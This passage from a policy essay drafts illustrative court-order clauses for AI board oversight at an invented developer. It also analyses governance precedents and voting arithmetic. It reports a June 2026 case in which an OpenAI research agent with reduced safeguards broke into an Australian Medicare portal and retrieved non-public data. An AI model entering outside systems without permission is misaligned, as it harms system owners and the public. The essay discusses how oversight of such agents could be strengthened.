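> *Illustrative clause 5: approval.* Management may not carry out a decision listed in clause 3 until the committee approves it or 14 days pass without a vote. If the committee refuses, it must explain in writing what is missing. After another 30 days, the full board may overrule it by a recorded vote, but must then send its reasons to the FTC and the state. If the committee refuses to let agents reach outside computers, the board may not overrule it until the assessor confirms that the limits on those agents work.

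This gives the committee more power than Samsung's, which can only advise, but less than OpenAI's, which can halt a release. The board of a company with a controlling founder might overrule the committee often, but it would have to give the authorities its reasons each time.

A full veto would offer more protection if the committee's judgement were good. It would also let two directors out of three block a company's most important product indefinitely, even though experts may honestly disagree about the risk. The draft therefore makes refusals hardest to overrule where the question is easiest to test. An assessor can check whether an agent can get past a network block, but cannot test as directly whether a model is safe for public use.

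The delay is modest if the committee works quickly. Six reviews a year at 14 days each would total 84 days, and some of that time would overlap with work the unit had to do anyway. A refused release could wait 44 days, which is a long time in AI development.

### What the committee hears

> *Illustrative clause 6: information from staff.* The AI unit's heads of safety testing and security must each meet the committee every month without other managers present. They must bring full test results as well as summaries. Any employee or contractor may write to the committee directly, and Larkfield may not punish them for it. The committee may question anyone at Larkfield and read any record.

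Alphabet's 2025 settlement is the closest precedent. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) describes direct reporting lines from the company's most senior compliance officials to the new risk and compliance committee. Larkfield's clause reaches further down the organisation, because a compliance official may know only what the testers have chosen to pass on. It is too early to say how well Alphabet's version works. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board created the committee in October 2025, and it met only once that year.

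> *Illustrative clause 7: certification.* Every quarter, the head of the AI unit and the chief executive must each certify that the unit sent the committee every decision listed in clause 3, that each safeguard the committee relied on passed its latest test, and that they have read the assessor's latest report. They must list every exception.

Facebook's chief executive also signs, but the assessor's findings are not among the sources he must rely on. Clause 7 adds them. It also adds the head of the AI unit, because the chief executive of a large listed parent company may know little about how a particular model performed in testing.

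> *Illustrative clause 8: the assessor.* Larkfield, the FTC and the state choose the assessor jointly. Larkfield pays a fixed fee into an account that the court controls. The assessor tests models and safeguards directly and sends each report to the committee, the FTC and the state on the same day. At least 21 days before each quarterly meeting, the unit sends the assessor a list of every model update, including those the unit considered too small for review.

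Joint selection comes from Meta's 2026 settlement with the states, and the separate account comes from the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors. The list is adapted from the Facebook order, which requires the company's compliance officers to send the assessor a list of all the quarter's privacy decisions, including routine ones, before each quarterly meeting. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia version also requires the assessor to identify the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient. A real order for Larkfield should copy that requirement because it makes a vague favourable report harder to write.

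### Deadlines and exit

> *Illustrative clause 9: incidents.* Within 14 days of any agent run that could reach outside computers, staff must check the run's records for unauthorised access. If they have reason to suspect that an agent entered an outside system without permission or caused harm there, Larkfield must notify the committee, the assessor, the FTC, the state and the system's owner within 72 hours. It must use a named contact and get an acknowledgement. Larkfield must send a full report within 30 days of the first notice, with updates every 30 days until it has fixed the problem.

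The updates every 30 days come from the Facebook order, and the 72-hour deadline comes from Europe's general time limit for reporting breaches of personal data to regulators. The duty to check records has no direct precedent among the board cases, but without it a company could avoid the 72-hour deadline by not checking them.

> *Illustrative clause 10: term and exit.* The order lasts ten years. After five years, Larkfield may ask the judge to end it if two assessments in a row found no serious unresolved problem and Larkfield met every incident deadline. If a court finds a breach, the ten years start again. The parties must update the annex every year, and the judge decides any disagreement. While the order lasts, Larkfield may not move its legal home to another state or set a minimum shareholding for bringing derivative suits.

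The early-exit provision is based on the Wells Fargo order, which required the bank to satisfy the Federal Reserve and an outside reviewer before it could grow again. The ten-year term falls between the 20 years of Facebook's order and the four years for which Alphabet guaranteed most of its reforms. A fixed 20-year term would give Larkfield no reward for doing well, and the technical annex would be out of date long before the term ended.

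Larkfield has some reason to hide problems as the five-year mark approaches. The assessor's direct testing reduces that risk without removing it.

### Four events that could defeat the draft

*The unit moves to a new subsidiary.* Larkfield transfers its models and 900 researchers to a new company in Ireland. If Larkfield owns all of it, clause 2 applies from the first day, whatever the company is called. If Larkfield then sells 60% to outside investors, it may no longer control the business, and a definition based only on control might stop applying. Clause 2 would prevent the sale until the new company agreed to the order.

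The new company needs its own committee because Larkfield's directors could not block decisions at a business that Larkfield no longer controlled. But if 300 of the 900 researchers resigned and started a rival without Larkfield's models, the order would ordinarily not bind them. That is probably the right result, since most of them had nothing to do with the deception.

*The founder declines to re-elect a member.* Without clause 4, the founder could do this alone. If the founder voted against the member and 80% of the other shareholders' votes were in favor, the member would get 38.4% of the total (80% of the other shareholders' 48%). Under a rule like Alphabet's, which requires a majority of the voting power present, the member would fall short and the board would expect the member to offer to resign.

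Even under a two-thirds rule like Facebook's, Larkfield's founder would need just 30.6% of the other votes to remove the member. Under clause 4, the founder has personally promised the court to vote for the member, so breaking that promise would be contempt. In a removal vote, however, the founder would vote to match the result among the other shareholders.

The founder could still make the job unpleasant enough for the member to resign. An order could require departing members to give the authorities their reasons in private. It could also require Larkfield to publish the other shareholders' votes separately, which would show how much independent support a member had. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged Meta's shareholders to support a similar proposal to report voting results by class of share.

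*The unit splits a release into small updates.* Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of its ability to break into computers, and Larkfield improves it in five steps of 4 points each. If the order compared each update with the one before, no update would reach the 10-point threshold, and the model would climb to 60 without a review. Clause 3 compares each update with the last version the committee reviewed:

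| Update | Score | Gain since last review | Review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | No |
| Second | 48 | 8 | No |
| Third | 52 | 12 | Yes |
| Fourth | 56 | 4 | No |
| Fifth | 60 | 8 | No |

The committee would get one review during a 20-point rise, plus the regular review every six months. Larkfield might instead finish the stronger model privately and release it in stages, but the model's first use by staff elsewhere in Larkfield would require a review. An improvement that the listed tests do not measure is harder to catch. The annual update of the annex and the assessor's full list of changes both help, but neither guarantees that anyone will notice the improvement in time.

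*An agent causes harm outside the company.* This happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data.

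OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

The 30-day clause in the Facebook order would have done little here. It covers only incidents in which outsiders misuse the data of Facebook's own users. Even with a broader definition of an incident, the 30 days would run from when the company had "verified or otherwise confirmed" it. If OpenAI confirmed the breach on 12 August, its email, sent 83 days after the breach, would have come a day before the deadline of 11 September. If OpenAI confirmed the breach before 11 August, the email would have been late, but the published timeline does not show whether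 it did.

Larkfield's clause 9 would have set much earlier deadlines:

| Step | What happened at OpenAI | Latest date under clause 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 19 June | 19 June |
| Company checks the agent's records | By 12 August | 3 July |
| Company notifies the system's owner | 10 September | 6 July |
| Full report | No fixed deadline | 5 August |

The owner would have heard 66 days sooner if the check had caught the breach. If staff had missed it until 12 August, the 72-hour rule would still have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. Checking so many runs within two weeks would need automated monitoring, which would produce false alarms and miss some real break-ins. A company that could not check its agents' records that quickly could give fewer agents access to outside computers.

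According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. That is understandable, but the owner of a vulnerable system needs a warning before a complete explanation. Clause 9 therefore separates the warning from the explanation. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

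Part of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Clause 9 therefore requires a named contact and an acknowledgement.

### Objections to using such an order for AI

Part-time directors may not understand advanced AI well enough to oversee it. But when Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal on board oversight of AI in 2026, it said that its "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" made new requirements unnecessary, and that the whole board was responsible for the risks. The proposal failed, as did the other nine from shareholders that year.

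But expertise on a board helps less if the experts are not on the committee that does the work. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, but he does not sit on the risk and compliance committee. According to Alphabet, that committee has the same three members and the same chair as the audit committee, which met 13 times in 2025. The settlement gave the risk and compliance committee separate meetings, but the same people still have to prepare for both committees.

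Directors can oversee a safety test without rerunning it by asking who ran it, how long the testers had and which conclusions the testers disputed. The board needs someone who can recognise a poor answer, which is why clause 4 requires experience. Such people are hard to find because many of those who have tested advanced models work for a few developers or own shares in them, and a director with a stake in a rival might benefit from delaying Larkfield.

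A more serious difficulty is that experts have no agreed standard for a safe model, so certifying one as "safe" would mean little. Under Clause 7, executives therefore certify facts that someone can check, such as "Every agent test ran behind a network block that passed its latest check." A statement such as "Our AI safety programme is effective" would have the same weakness as the Facebook certification.

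Larkfield could accurately certify that it had sent every decision to the committee and kept every safeguard working, and still release a model that caused harm nobody had thought to test for. PwC's favourable reports on Facebook show how easily a company can pass a checklist while the underlying problem continues. The certification can support, but not replace, the directors' judgement about a release.

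The hardest objection to answer is that orders usually follow harm. Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends for years after its first FTC order, and the privacy committee did not exist until 2020. In the Larkfield example, the authorities act before an agent breaks into anything, because the false statement is itself a violation. That works only if a company makes a false statement and someone reports it. The FTC would have much less to use against a developer that promised nothing about its test environment.

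If the harm is irreversible, a settlement after the first case would come far too late. Legislation can set duties before anyone breaks a promise, and the Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. An order is better suited to preventing a company from failing a second time.

Larkfield could also complain that its rivals do not have to wait 14 days before a release. The complaint has some merit, especially if customers choose whichever model comes out first, and safety would not improve much if those customers moved to a less careful developer. But the order remedies Larkfield's own deception, and rivals can avoid a similar order by telling the truth about their tests.

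An order may influence other companies indirectly. Evan Epstein, a governance expert whom the shareholders' lawyers at Scott+Scott relied on in the Alphabet case, said that the new committee "could set a precedent for the broader industry". He was supporting a settlement the lawyers wanted approved, so his statement is more a hopeful prediction than evidence. A fairer way to reduce the disadvantage to the company bound by the order would be to let a judge replace any clause once a law imposed an equivalent duty on all large developers.

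### Companies without a controlling shareholder

The draft focuses so heavily on the founder because 52% of the votes is enough to fill every board seat. Mark Zuckerberg is in a similar position at Meta, with 60.8% of the votes according to the company's 2026 proxy statement. Alphabet has two large holders. On 6 April 2026, Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin had 25.3%.

Microsoft and Amazon give each ordinary share one vote. No Microsoft director or executive holds as much as 1% of the company. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, had roughly 9% of its votes in 2025.

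The table shows how much help these people would need to replace a director at an annual meeting, or to remove one under a two-thirds rule like Facebook's. It assumes that every shareholder votes.

| Company and holder | Share of all votes | Other votes needed for a majority | Other votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Zuckerberg | 60.8% | None | 15.0% |
| Alphabet: Page and Brin together | 52.7% | None | 29.5% |
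| Larkfield (invented): founder | 52% | None | 30.6% |
| Alphabet: Page alone | 27.4% | 31.1% | 54.1% |
| Amazon: Bezos | About 9% | About 45% | About 63% |
| Microsoft: any director or executive | Under 1% | About 50% | About 67% |

A two-thirds rule would be much stronger at Microsoft or Amazon than at Meta, because anyone trying to remove a committee member there would have to persuade most of the other shareholders. At Microsoft and Amazon, the board is a greater threat to a committee member, because it could leave them off its list of candidates. The duty to renominate in clause 4 would address that threat, and it binds the company without a founder's signature.

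The founder's voting promises would have little effect at Amazon and none at Microsoft. An investor who wanted faster AI releases could try to persuade the big fund managers to vote out a cautious director at the annual meeting. The order should not prevent this entirely, since shareholders may have good reasons to replace a director. But it could require the company to tell shareholders before the vote whether the director had recently refused to approve a release.

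A controlling founder also makes some terms easier to obtain. Larkfield's founder can guarantee an ordinary amendment to the certificate of incorporation with one signature. At Microsoft, an authority that wanted such an amendment would have to make the settlement conditional on a shareholder vote. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state, so the drafters would also have to follow that state's company law instead of Delaware's.

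At Alphabet, an authority should ask both founders to sign. If only Page promised to support a committee member, Brin would need 52.2% of the votes that neither founder holds to defeat that member ((50 − 25.3)/47.3). That would be difficult to get, so even one signature would give the member considerable protection. If neither signed, the two founders could replace the member without anyone else's votes.
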